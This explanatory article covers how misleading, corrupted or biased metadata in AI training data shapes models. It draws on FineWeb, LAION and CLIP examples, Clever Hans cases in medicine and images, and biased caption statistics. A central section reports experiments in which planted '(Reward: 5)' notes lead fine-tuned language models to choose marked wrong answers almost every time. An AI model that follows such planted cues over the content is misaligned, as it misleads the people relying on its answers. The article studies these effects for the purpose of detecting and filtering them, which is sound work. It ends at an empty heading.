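# Detecting and filtering misleading or biased metadata in AI training data

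## What metadata is and how it enters training

Chatbots, image generators and similar systems learn from very large collections of examples, and nearly every example comes with metadata. Metadata here means information that accompanies an example but isn't the content developers want a model to learn, such as where a text came from, when a crawler fetched it, what language it is in, or how highly someone rated it. Each kind of metadata, such as the source address, is called a field. Developers use fields to sort through far more material than anyone could read, and some fields go straight into the text a model trains on. Fields can be wrong, and the errors can be mostly about certain people. Even an accurate field can let a model make predictions without learning from the content. In any of these cases, a model can pick up patterns that a person who knew where the field came from would discount.

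### A web page and a photograph

FineWeb is a public collection of English web text that the company Hugging Face built for training language models. The *FineWeb Datasheet* shows one complete record from it. The record's text describes a dessert of peanut-flavoured cream served over jam. Its metadata includes an address at allrecipes.co.uk, a date (15 October 2021), a language tag ("en"), a language score of 0.949 and a length of 69 tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that language models process.

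The dessert's name is missing from the text but appears in the address, which contains the words "peanut-butter-and-jam-creme-brulee". More generally, according to *Beyond URLs* (2025), a study of which metadata helps a language model in training, the domain of an address usually corresponds to a page's format and quality, and the part after it to the topic.

The other fields need more care. The date is the day a crawler fetched the page, which may be years after somebody wrote it. An automatic classifier, not the page's author, assigns the language tag and its score. A quality score appears only in a later, smaller collection, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu*, where a blog page about Meller's chameleon has 3.41 on a scale from 0 to 5. This score is a small model's estimate of how a large language model would rate the page's usefulness in school teaching. Hugging Face had the large model rate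 500,000 pages, trained the much smaller model to imitate those ratings, and ran it over the whole collection.

Images come with other kinds of metadata, such as alt-text, the description a web page provides for readers who cannot see the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that combine images and text, reproduces a photograph from the Conceptual Captions collection with its alt-text, which says that a Pakistani worker is helping to clear debris from the Taj Mahal Hotel in Balakot, Pakistan, on 7 November 2005. A photograph can show a worker and debris, but it can hardly show the date, and it cannot show the hotel's name unless a sign is visible. The makers of Conceptual Captions therefore replaced many such specifics with more general words. Other collections store more about each image. The fields in *LAION-400M* (2021) include the image's address, licence, height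 and width, a tag for unsafe content, and a score for how well the caption matches the image.

Whether a caption counts as metadata depends on how it is used. In a picture archive it is metadata, but for a system that learns to write captions, it is what the system is trained to produce. A field's effect on a model depends on where the field enters training, so understanding that effect requires a rough idea of what training is.

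### What training changes

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are developed in several stages, and recent gains have come increasingly from the stages after the first.

Pretraining is that first and largest stage. The model receives a document and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. It does this by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual next token, summed over the document. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained a model this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and published its training data. Anything that helps the model predict the next token lowers the loss, whether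 it is a fact about the world or a fact about a website, such as recipe sites being written differently from court reports.

Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples, which developers choose to shape the model's behaviour. A typical example pairs a request with a good response, and the loss usually counts only the tokens of the response. The model therefore learns to produce the response from everything in the request, including stray annotations. StepFun fine-tuned *Step 3.5 Flash*, a language model it described in February 2026, on 871,000 examples containing 7.23 billion tokens. Pretraining had used about 17.6 trillion tokens, some 2,400 times as many.

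In preference tuning, each example holds a request and two answers, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Direct preference optimization, the method Ettinger and colleagues used, measures this change against the model as it stood before this stage, and a setting called β controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. The examples don't include reasons for the preference, so if the better answers also tend to be longer, or to come from one source, the model also learns from that difference. Olmo 3 and Step 3.5 Flash also went through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those that earn a high score.

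### Four routes from a field to a model

Metadata enters training most directly as text in the model's input. StepFun placed a short, human-readable string before each pretraining document, giving its content type (code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. This practice is usually called metadata conditioning, and StepFun cites earlier work in which it made pretraining more efficient. The model predicts every token of the document with the string already in its context.

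A field can also be the target, meaning the output that training pushes the model to produce. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun trained the model to predict the string as well as the document. The loss for one example was then

L = −log P(M) − log P(x | M).

The first term trains the model to predict the metadata, while the second gives it the metadata as input. After that initial phase, StepFun dropped the first term and kept the second, hypothesising that the model had by then learned to use the metadata string. While the first term is in use, training rewards the model for producing a document's language tag even if the tag is wrong. After the term is dropped, a wrong tag can still affect how the model interprets the document.

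Captions can take either of these two routes. A captioning model learns to produce them, while an image generator uses them as descriptions of the picture it should draw. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which presents an image generator, treats web captions as context of known origin "rather than ground truth". It scores how well each caption matches its image, keeps the captions that match well, and replaces those that match poorly. For the cases in between, a captioning model uses both the image and the web text to write a fuller description, which preserves names that no one could recover from the image alone.

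Metadata such as that matching score can also determine whether an example is kept or dropped. *Who's in and who's out* (2024) describes the standard procedure for image collections. A model called CLIP turns the image and the caption into two lists of numbers, and the pair is kept if the cosine similarity between the lists exceeds a threshold. A threshold can also remove most of a text dataset, as when Hugging Face kept only FineWeb pages with an educational score of at least 3 and dropped 92% of the dataset. That threshold applied to the rounded score, so a travel site's page on Croatian heritage was kept with a score of 2.53.

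Finally, a field can determine how much an example counts. StepFun used six small classifiers to sort web documents into five quality tiers, discarded the bottom two, and sampled more heavily from the higher remaining tiers. Its crawler also balanced categories of site so that shopping pages and online tools would not make up too much of the collection. Ettinger and colleagues used a similar method, quality-aware upsampling, which repeats higher-scoring documents more often.

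The training of Step 3.5 Flash, a current model, therefore used metadata in all four ways. These uses call for different checks. When a metadata field is part of the model's input, a tester can change the field and see how the answer changes. This test doesn't work for a score used only to filter or weight the training data, because the model never receives the score. Testers have to examine the data instead, looking for documents that a bad score caused to be left out or repeated too often.

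### Four faults

Corrupted metadata is missing or scrambled. The date field is empty in every sample row that Hugging Face displays for FineWeb-Edu. This loss can be partly repaired because the file path in those rows contains a time stamp from 16 May 2013. Alt-text has worse problems. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critical study of image-text collections, cites earlier work that found alt-text coverage of only about 50% even on reputable, busy websites, and descriptions cluttered with file names and special characters.

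Metadata is misleading when it is false. For example, one FineWeb-Edu row is a blog post that opens in Portuguese and then quotes an English passage from Wikipedia, but its language tag is "en". The score accompanying the tag is only 0.658, while most neighbouring rows score above 0.9, so the low score is a sign that the tag may be wrong.

Some fields are accurate but mislead anyone who mistakes them for something else. One of the same rows contains a guide to winning science fairs that dates from December 1960 but was crawled in 2013. A developer who took the crawl date for the date of writing would be off by more than fifty years. Quality scores can be misread in the same way. A page that presents an old Chinese calendar as a way to tell the sex of an unborn child has an educational score of 3.125, which is high enough to keep it in the dataset. The scoring instructions cover relevance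 to teaching, coherence and school level, but not whether the page is true.

Biased metadata is wrong more often for some groups than for others. Suppose a language classifier rejects 2% of English pages overall but 20% of those in one dialect. A filter that relies on it will remove pages in that dialect at ten times the overall rate, which the 2% figure alone doesn't show. Random errors tend to blur what a model learns, but when errors are concentrated on one group, the model learns a consistent mistake about that group or has little data to learn from. Hugging Face gives this as its reason for avoiding two common tools when building FineWeb: filters that define quality as similarity to a "gold" source such as Wikipedia, which tend to remove text in particular dialects, and toxicity classifiers, which tend to flag text about particular social identities. Alt-text can also be biased, with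 stereotyped and offensive descriptions of people.

The remaining fault can occur even when a field is accurate. A field is a cue if the model can see it and it helps predict the target during training, and a cue can predict the answer so well that the model can rely on it instead of the content. Jia and Wu (2026) give a clear example in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*. They fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which the correct option always carried the note "(Reward: 5)" and every other option "(Reward: 0)". All the training answers were right. When they moved the "(Reward: 5)" note to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97 to 100% of the items in a test of common sense. The models were fairly small, at 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the notes were artificial, so the experiment does not show how often real training data contain such a cue. It does show that checking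 fields for accuracy is not enough, because the notes in the training data would have passed.

A link like this is called a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but not where the model is used.

### A thousand forum answers

An invented data set can illustrate these distinctions with numbers. It holds 1,000 answers from an online forum, 500 acceptable and 500 not. Some are tagged "Verified", which is supposed to mean that a moderator has checked the answer and found it sound.

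| | "Verified" | No tag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptable | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Unacceptable | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The tag is false on 50 answers and missing from another 50 that should have it. If most of those 100 errors affected people writing in a second language, the tag would also be biased. Cue reliability (p) is the share of training examples in which the cue points to the correct target. Here p = (450 + 450) / 1,000 = 0.9, so the tag is highly predictive.

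The effect of the tag's errors depends on how the tag is used in training. If a developer used it as the target instead of judging each answer carefully, 100 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong, or 10% label noise. Keeping only the tagged answers would leave 500, 50 of them bad, and discard 50 good ones. Counting tagged answers twice would raise the acceptable share from 50% to about 63% (950 of 1,500) without removing any answers.

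The most important case for testing and repair is when the model receives each answer with its tag, if it has one, and must classify the answer as acceptable or unacceptable. All 1,000 targets are correct in this case. The model could learn to judge the answers, or it could learn to output "acceptable" whenever the tag is present and "unacceptable" otherwise. This shortcut gives the correct output for 900 examples without using the answers' text, so only the other 100 train the model against it.

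## How a model learns to follow misleading metadata

In the forum example, the "Verified" tag agrees with the correct verdict on 900 of 1,000 answers. Because of the arithmetic of training, a model learns to depend on such a tag, and it would do so just as readily if the agreement were accidental.

### What the loss measures

When a model chooses among fixed answers, training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss,

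L = −(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, mᵢ).

N is the number of examples, xᵢ is the content of example i, mᵢ is any metadata in the input, and yᵢ is the target. The loss reaches zero when the model gives every target a probability of 1. A model that gives each of the two forum verdicts a probability of 0.5 has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693.

The model computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step adjusts the model's parameters to raise the score of the target answer, y, in proportion to 1 − P(y), where P(y) is the probability the model gave the target. The same step lowers each other answer's score in proportion to that answer's probability. These adjustments strengthen the influence of any feature that pointed to the target.

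At the start, the model gives every verdict a probability of 0.5, so each forum answer contributes a gradient of the same size, 0.5. The 900 answers with a correct tag strengthen the link between tag and verdict, and the 100 with a wrong tag weaken it. The link grows until the two effects balance, which happens when the model gives the tag's verdict a probability of 0.9. The 900 answers then contribute 0.1 each and the other 100 contribute 0.9 each, so both groups total 90. By this point the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.325, although the model has used only the tags and not the text of the answers.

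This calculation doesn't depend on why the tag predicts good answers. Moderators might read every answer carefully, or they might tag friends who happen to write well, but the training steps are the same if the counts are the same. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) makes this point formally by distinguishing P(Y | X), how often an outcome accompanies a feature, from P(Y | do(X)), how often the outcome would follow if someone set the feature by hand. The loss used to train language models gives identical adjustments for both. Adding a "Verified" tag to a bad answer doesn't improve the answer, but the training data record only the tags that were already there.

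### The odds with five options

Multiple-choice questions make the strength of a cue easy to calculate. Suppose each question has five options, and a note marks the correct one with probability p and otherwise marks one of the four wrong ones at random. Given only the note, the marked option is correct with probability p and each other option with probability (1 − p)/4. The marked option is therefore 4p/(1 − p) times as likely to be correct as any other option.

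| Cue reliability p | Marked option against any other single option | Lowest loss from the cue alone | Contradicting examples per 8,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 1 to 1 | 1.609 | 6,400 |
| 0.50 | 4 to 1 | 1.386 | 4,000 |
| 0.90 | 36 to 1 | 0.464 | 800 |
| 0.95 | 76 to 1 | 0.268 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 396 to 1 | 0.070 | 80 |
| 1.00 | no limit | 0 | 0 |

A model can also combine the note with evidence from the question. If the note's placement doesn't depend on the question, the odds from the two sources multiply. Suppose the wording alone makes the correct option 20 times as likely as a particular wrong option, and the note is on that wrong option. At p = 0.5, the correct option still leads by 20 to 4, but at p = 0.95, the wrong option leads by 76 to 20. A model that predicted the training data as well as possible would choose the wrong option in the second case. This policy would work well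 across the training set as a whole, but it becomes a problem on data where the note is less reliable.

When the note marks the correct answer in every training example (p = 1), no evidence from the question could outweigh it. As the model comes to rely on the note, the loss and its gradients approach zero, which leaves little signal to train the model to answer the questions themselves. Answering the question and picking the marked option fit the training set equally well, so the loss does not determine which the model will do when the two disagree.

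### A note on every correct answer

Jia and Wu tested that case with their "(Reward: 5)" notes on Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, with the correct letter as the target. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They also trained control models on the task without notes.

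The two main measures are the cue-following rate, which is the share of test questions on which the model picks a wrong option that the note marks, and cue-free accuracy, which is the share it answers correctly with the notes removed. Jia and Wu also trained separate models with other words in place of "Reward", including the made-up word "Florp".

| Word in the training notes | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
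|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward | 97.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Score | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Temperature | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Florp | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| No notes (control, tested with "Reward") | 16.4% | 12.7% | 12.3% |
| Mean cue-free accuracy after training with notes | 78% | 78% | 72% |

All rows but the last give cue-following rates. The controls' rates of 12 to 16% are low, but the notes probably still influenced the controls, because a model that ignored the notes and answered 80% of questions correctly would pick the marked wrong option only about 5% of the time by chance. In other runs, the controls followed the note on 8.7 to 32.0% of questions.

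The models trained with notes could still answer questions without them, with accuracy within about 2 to 8 percentage points of the controls'. When a note marked a wrong option, their accuracy fell to nearly zero. The note did more than break ties between plausible options. In Qwen3's internal scores, the correct letter led the designated wrong letter by an average of 13.4 points without a note, but the wrong letter led by 22.9 when a note marked it.

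Jia and Wu also tried notes that carried no information. When they placed "(Reward: 5)" on a random option, the models chose that option on 99 to 100% of questions, and accuracy fell to 22–26%, roughly how often the note was on the correct answer. When they put it on every option, Qwen3 and Llama still answered 80% and 74% of questions correctly, but Gemma answered only 37% correctly.

The "Florp" result means that a model can learn the cue without associating the word with praise. The numbers 5 and 0 still look like ratings, though, so the models might have drawn on what they already knew about scores. A further experiment makes that less likely to be the full explanation. Jia and Wu trained Qwen3 with a short extra description, and no number, on the correct option. When they moved the description to a wrong option, the model chose that option on 99.8% of questions, compared with 5.6% for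 the control.

At test time, the wording of a note affected how often the models followed it. Qwen3 trained on "Reward" followed notes that said "points" on 96.0% of questions, "Florp" on 80.7%, "Temperature" on 54.7% and "Cost" on 23.3%. Llama followed "Cost" notes on 67.9% of questions on average, but the rate varied widely between training runs. Across a wider set of words, the ranking was not consistent between models.

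### How reliable the cue has to be

To find out when this dependence begins, Jia and Wu varied the cue's reliability, p, while keeping every target correct. They used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, rewritten as multiple-choice questions. Cue-following rose steeply at high reliability, and the midpoint of the rise fell between about p = 0.86 and p = 0.94, depending on the model. Gemma needed a more reliable cue than the other two models. These results fit the odds calculation, in which a cue has to outweigh what the model gets from the question. They also show that two models trained on the same data can differ sharply in how much they depend on a field.

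In one experiment, Qwen3 was trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, three times at each of two levels of note reliability (p). At p = 0.5 the note still carried information, but the model followed it to a wrong option on only 5.3% of questions. At p = 1 that rose to 94.6%, while accuracy without notes fell from 91.0% to 86.0%. A developer who tested the model only without notes would have seen just the five-point drop and might have dismissed it.

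On GSM8K, by contrast, cue-free accuracy fell from 81–87% at p = 0.5 to 32–41% at p = 1, a loss that would be easy to notice. Jia and Wu do not offer a cause for the difference, because the two experiments also differed in format and training settings. The models may have had more to learn from the GSM8K training. Before fine-tuning, they scored only 9–16% in this short-answer format, partly because more than half their outputs contained no readable answer. If so, with a perfect cue they would not have needed to learn the rest.

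The number of parameters trained made little difference. Olmo-3-7B strongly followed the cue when it was highly reliable, both with eight sizes of LoRA and when Jia and Wu trained all the model's parameters, though full training required a more reliable cue.

### Small shares, other formats and preference tuning

A model can learn to follow a cue that appears on only a few training examples. Jia and Wu trained Qwen3 and Gemma on 6,000 questions, of which only 61 had notes, always marking the correct option. When the note marked a wrong option at test time, Qwen3 answered 49.6% of questions correctly and Gemma 47.8%, compared with 66.8% and 81.5% for separate controls. Raising the share of annotated training questions from about 1% to 10% lowered accuracy to 10.4% and 8.0%. Accuracy on questions without notes stayed at about 88% for Qwen3 and 81% for Gemma. Jia and Wu ran each mixture once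 and tested the controls on a different number of questions, so the drop between 1% and 10% is better evidence than the difference between the controls and the models trained with 1% annotated questions. They did not test whether the number of annotated examples or their share of the training set matters more.

The dependence also extended to fields absent from fine-tuning. Qwen3 was fine-tuned only on "Reward" notes, but it chose a wrong option labelled "Quality: High" on 80.0% of questions. The rate was 86.0% when the wrong option had a made-up reward-model score, 91.3% with a star rating and 97.7% with a score out of ten. In another probe, the prompt offered a reward of 5 for answering 42 to mathematics problems. The model answered 42 on 79.5% of them, 52 percentage points more than the control. So a developer who removed the field that caused the dependence could still have a model that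 responds to similar fields.

The models followed an explicit statement of correctness more often than a reward note. When the correct option was labelled "(Correct answer)" and another option carried the reward note, Qwen3 followed the reward note on 13.8% of questions, and Llama chose the option labelled correct on 96.9%. In an earlier run, the reward note was followed 78.6% of the time, but Jia and Wu could not reproduce that result and withdrew it. Both signals were annotations, so the experiment doesn't show that the models prefer the truth.

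Preference tuning also produced dependence on the note, at least in Qwen3. Jia and Wu used direct preference optimization on the same 8,000 questions, training the model to prefer the correct letter to a random wrong one. The resulting models started to reason before answering and reached the test's short output limit, so the comparison relies on which answer letter had the highest score at the start of the response. With the note on a wrong option, that option scored highest on 80.9% of questions at β = 0.05 and 61.9% at β = 0.1, compared with 99.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. A higher β holds the model closer to its starting point, which could explain the weaker effect. But the measure was already unreliable at β = 0.1, where the model favoured option A on most questions even without a note, and at β = 0.5 it favoured option A on all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning also used a learning rate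 ten times as high, which makes the two methods harder to compare.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) found much smaller effects on one instruction-following task. Three Llama models averaged 40.1% accuracy after direct preference optimization when the training data had a spurious ratio of 10%, and 37.1% when the ratio was 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 32.9% at the 90% ratio.

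### What the experiments leave open

One control complicates this explanation. Jia and Wu fine-tuned Qwen3 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, with no annotated questions. The model still chose wrong options marked "(Reward: 5)" on 59.7% of questions. Replacing 5% of the Alpaca examples with annotated questions raised this to 86.0%. Much of the tendency was therefore present without training on the cue, at least in this model. Training on CommonsenseQA without notes may suppress the tendency, and training with notes may remove the suppression. Jia and Wu did not measure how often the original models follow the cue in the answers they write, so they cannot say how much of the 97–100% rate came from their training.

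The dependence didn't appear to lead to bad behaviour more generally. Jia and Wu asked each model eight open-ended questions of a kind that had drawn hostile or dangerous answers from models fine-tuned on harmful data. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged none of the responses from models trained with notes. It flagged four from the controls and original models, one of them a safe refusal that pointed to a crisis line. The evidence is limited to one judge and a small set of questions, but it suggests that a model can follow a misleading field without having become misaligned more broadly.

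Evidence that real data sets acquire such cues by accident comes mostly from older work on images and medicine.

### Horses, patient numbers and X-rays

Researchers call models of this kind Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed able to count. The horse got about 90% of its answers right by reacting to the questioner (Samek and Müller, 2019, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*).

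The best-known modern case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a source tag, a copyright mark from the photographer, in a corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) traced the decisions of an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, back to individual pixels. For many horse pictures, the tag's pixels mattered most. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

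The model learned to use the tag to identify horses even though four-fifths of the horse pictures lacked it, because the tag was distinctive of horses. Nobody noticed for years because the test pictures came from the same collection, so using the tag improved the test results.

A deep neural network trained on the same pictures based its classification on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected it. But Lapuschkin and colleagues found that this network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that appeared when software padded the pictures to make them square. Deep networks also learn to respond to watermarks in other image collections. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added random Chinese characters to 998 pictures and measured how 20 networks trained on ImageNet responded. The outputs for some categories unrelated to text, such as "broom"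 and "apron", responded strongly, and in one network up to 285 of the 1,000 categories were sensitive to the characters. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, reported the same weakness in systems that detect unusual images.

In medicine, the cue has sometimes been a database field. The KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining competition, asked entrants to find breast cancer in scans from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had the disease. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) won partly by noticing that patient numbers predicted cancer, as they describe in *Breast Cancer Identification*. Among the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer. The rate was 1% for numbers between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7% for numbers above 4,000,000. The numbers apparently reflected where or when the organisers had obtained the cases. The organisers later said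 they had combined data from different periods to get more examples of cancer.

One task was to list as many certainly healthy patients as possible, and any list that included someone with cancer was disqualified. The team's models typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients when they didn't use patient numbers, and after around 1,100 when they did. This improvement would be worthless in a clinic, where a new patient's number doesn't indicate whether they have a tumour.

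Deleting the patient numbers would not have solved the problem, because the images themselves contained traces of their origin. Perlich and colleagues tried to predict which range a patient's number fell in, using the 117 measurements from healthy regions of the scans only. They reached an AUC of 0.865 for the lowest range. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Every entrant's model could have used these traces without the entrant knowing.

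Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that chest X-rays contain traces of the hospital they came from. In their data, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labeled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Ranking the combined X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

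A neural network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone, so a good part of its apparent skill came from telling the hospitals apart. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. It used the metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right, but most other regions of an image were also enough to identify the hospital.

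Zech and colleagues then varied the cue's strength, as Jia and Wu later did with text. They trained networks with the cross-entropy loss on samples of 20,000 patients, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When Mount Sinai and NIH patients had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' X-rays and 0.641 on Indiana's. Making the hospital more predictive of pneumonia made the network look better in development but perform worse on outside data. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

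Better models still have this kind of problem. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a speech model on the silent stretches of a widely used set of recordings. It identified which speakers had Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy, apparently from background noise. After noise removal and volume adjustment, accuracy on the silences fell to 63.1%.

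### Simplicity bias

In these cases, a model uses one feature when another would also work. A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before, or instead of, complicated ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of pictures of cows in fields. If grass is always present, a model has little reason to pay attention to the cow.

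Jia and Wu suggest that simplicity bias might explain their results, since finding the option with a 5 beside it seems easier than answering the question. They call this a hypothesis because they did not measure how complex either rule is. A direct test would keep p fixed and make the cue progressively harder to read. Another possible explanation, suggested by the Alpaca control, is that the models already tended to follow such marks before the experiment.

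The idea does have support in simpler settings. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studied a model with two inputs, one from the content and one from a cue. Write c for the strength of the content signal and s for the strength of the cue. For a two-way choice, the condition for simplicity bias is

s(2p − 1) > c.

The left side can be interpreted by looking at the first training step. When training starts from zero, this step increases the weight on the content in proportion to c. The weight on the cue increases in proportion to s(2p − 1), because examples that contradict the cue cancel some of those that support it. For the forum tag, with p = 0.9, the cue has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the content to gain more weight in that step. At p = 1, it only has to be stronger than the content. In experiments with a linear model, learning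 changed where the condition predicts, but a language model is much more complicated.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression. A good rule keeps down the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and then to describe the data with its help. In the forum example, the tag leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per answer, or 469 bits for 1,000 answers. A rule that judged every answer correctly from its text would save those 469 bits, so it would be worth learning only if it took fewer than 469 extra bits to describe. With 100,000 answers, the saving would be about 46,900 bits, enough to justify a much more complex rule. If the tag were perfectly reliable, there would be nothing to save, and more data of the same kind would never favour reading the answers. On a partly synthetic test, Kasetty and colleagues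 found that neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the order their theory predicts.

A preference for simplicity can help or hurt a model, depending on the data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that image models with a stronger simplicity bias coped better with some kinds of unfamiliar data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared two training algorithms on images of handwritten digits, each with an added pixel that indicated the digit. While the pixel was faint, the algorithm with the stronger simplicity bias did better, because the digit itself was the more prominent feature. Once the pixel was bright enough, that algorithm learned mainly from the pixel, and the other algorithm, which learned both features at once, did better.

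Identifying the simple feature in advance is harder in text than in images of cows, where a developer can mask out the grass. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a model can often predict the same passage from particular words, a sentence pattern, the style or the topic, so developers can't tell from a low loss which of them it used. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that simplicity bias has no known general remedy, and that its own method, developed for simpler tasks, ran into difficulty with language modelling.

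## What biased captions and labels teach

In the cases above, a misleading signal accompanied a target that was usually correct. When a model learns to match or produce captions, a prejudiced caption is itself the target. Training then rewards the prejudiced wording, and a model that ignored it would have a higher loss.

### Labels for people

ImageNet sorts photographs into categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It had 2,832 categories for people, and its curators recommended removing 2,674 of them, according to *Multimodal datasets*. Critics of large image collections had objected to labels that were ethnic slurs, outdated words, or categories that a photograph can't show.

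Suppose one such category is "debtor". A portrait doesn't show whether someone owes money, but a classifier can lower its loss by learning what the pictures labelled "debtor" have in common, perhaps worn clothes or dark skin. It will then give the same label to other people who look similar. Criticism of this kind also contributed to the withdrawal of two other image collections, MS Celeb and TinyImages.

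### How a caption becomes an association

CLIP, the model that image collections use as a filter, learns from free-form captions instead of a fixed list of categories. An image encoder and a text encoder produce the two lists of numbers that it compares. Training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. It takes a batch of image-caption pairs, computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption in the batch, and converts the similarities into probabilities. For image xᵢ, the probability of caption tⱼ is

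P(tⱼ | xᵢ) = exp(s · cos(xᵢ, tⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(xᵢ, tₖ)),

where s is a scale factor. The loss is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, with the image's own caption as the target, plus a matching term for picking the right image for each caption. Each training step therefore moves an image closer to its own caption and further from the other captions in the batch.

Suppose a crawler collects 1,000 photographs of hospital doctors, and the people who posted them often called the women nurses.

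| | Caption "nurse" | Caption "doctor" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Photographs of women | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Photographs of men | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

A batch might contain a woman captioned "nurse" and a man captioned "doctor", both in white coats. The coats don't help the model match the captions to the pictures, but visible signs of gender do, so the training step links "nurse" to those signs.

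If the captions were unrelated to gender, 175 of the women would have the caption "nurse". Instead, 300 women have it, 1.71 times as many, and 50 men have it, 0.29 times as many. In the ideal case, contrastive training makes the score, which is s times the cosine similarity, equal to the logarithm of this ratio plus a constant. The exponentiated score for "nurse" is then six times as high for a woman's photograph as for a man's. With s = 100, a common value in trained models, a difference of only 0.018 in cosine similarity produces this factor.

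Developers often use these models without further training, having them compare a new photograph with sentences such as "a photo of a nurse". Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) point out in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* that no later training stage then corrects the associations learned in the first. Image generators learn from the same pairs to produce images from text, so a request for a nurse tends to produce a picture of a woman.

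### Who appears alongside crime words

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in a real collection. LAION distributes links instead of pictures, and the copy the team downloaded in September 2022 had about 376 million of the original 414 million image-text pairs.

A detector drew 277 million boxes around people. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 200 million boxes in 108 million images. Three models that process both images and text then labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team trained a classifier on 100,000 of the boxes on which the models agreed, then used it to label the full collection. For race and ethnicity, the team searched the captions for related countries and terms,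 then used the same three models and trained a second classifier.

The labels record how people look, which may differ from how they identify. Two people checked 648 images for race and ethnicity. Their average agreement with the classifier was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with each other was only 0.65. More than half of the boxes had no clear race or ethnicity label.

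The team then searched the web captions for 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those images with the collection as a whole.

| Perceived group | Change in the group's share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---:|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Men | +57% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

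A rise of 206% means people perceived as Middle Eastern made up about three times their usual share. This is the same kind of ratio as the 1.71 in the nurse example, so contrastive training directly encourages a model to learn it. The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern, with 40% of the non-neutral captions for Middle Eastern people being negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women.

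These figures don't show how many of the captions were false or prejudiced. The word list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "battery", and a simple search counts a caption about a lawyer or a victim the same as one about a suspect. A model trained on the pairs also gets little help telling these people apart, because the caption describes the whole picture and rarely specifies who did what.

### From the counts to the models

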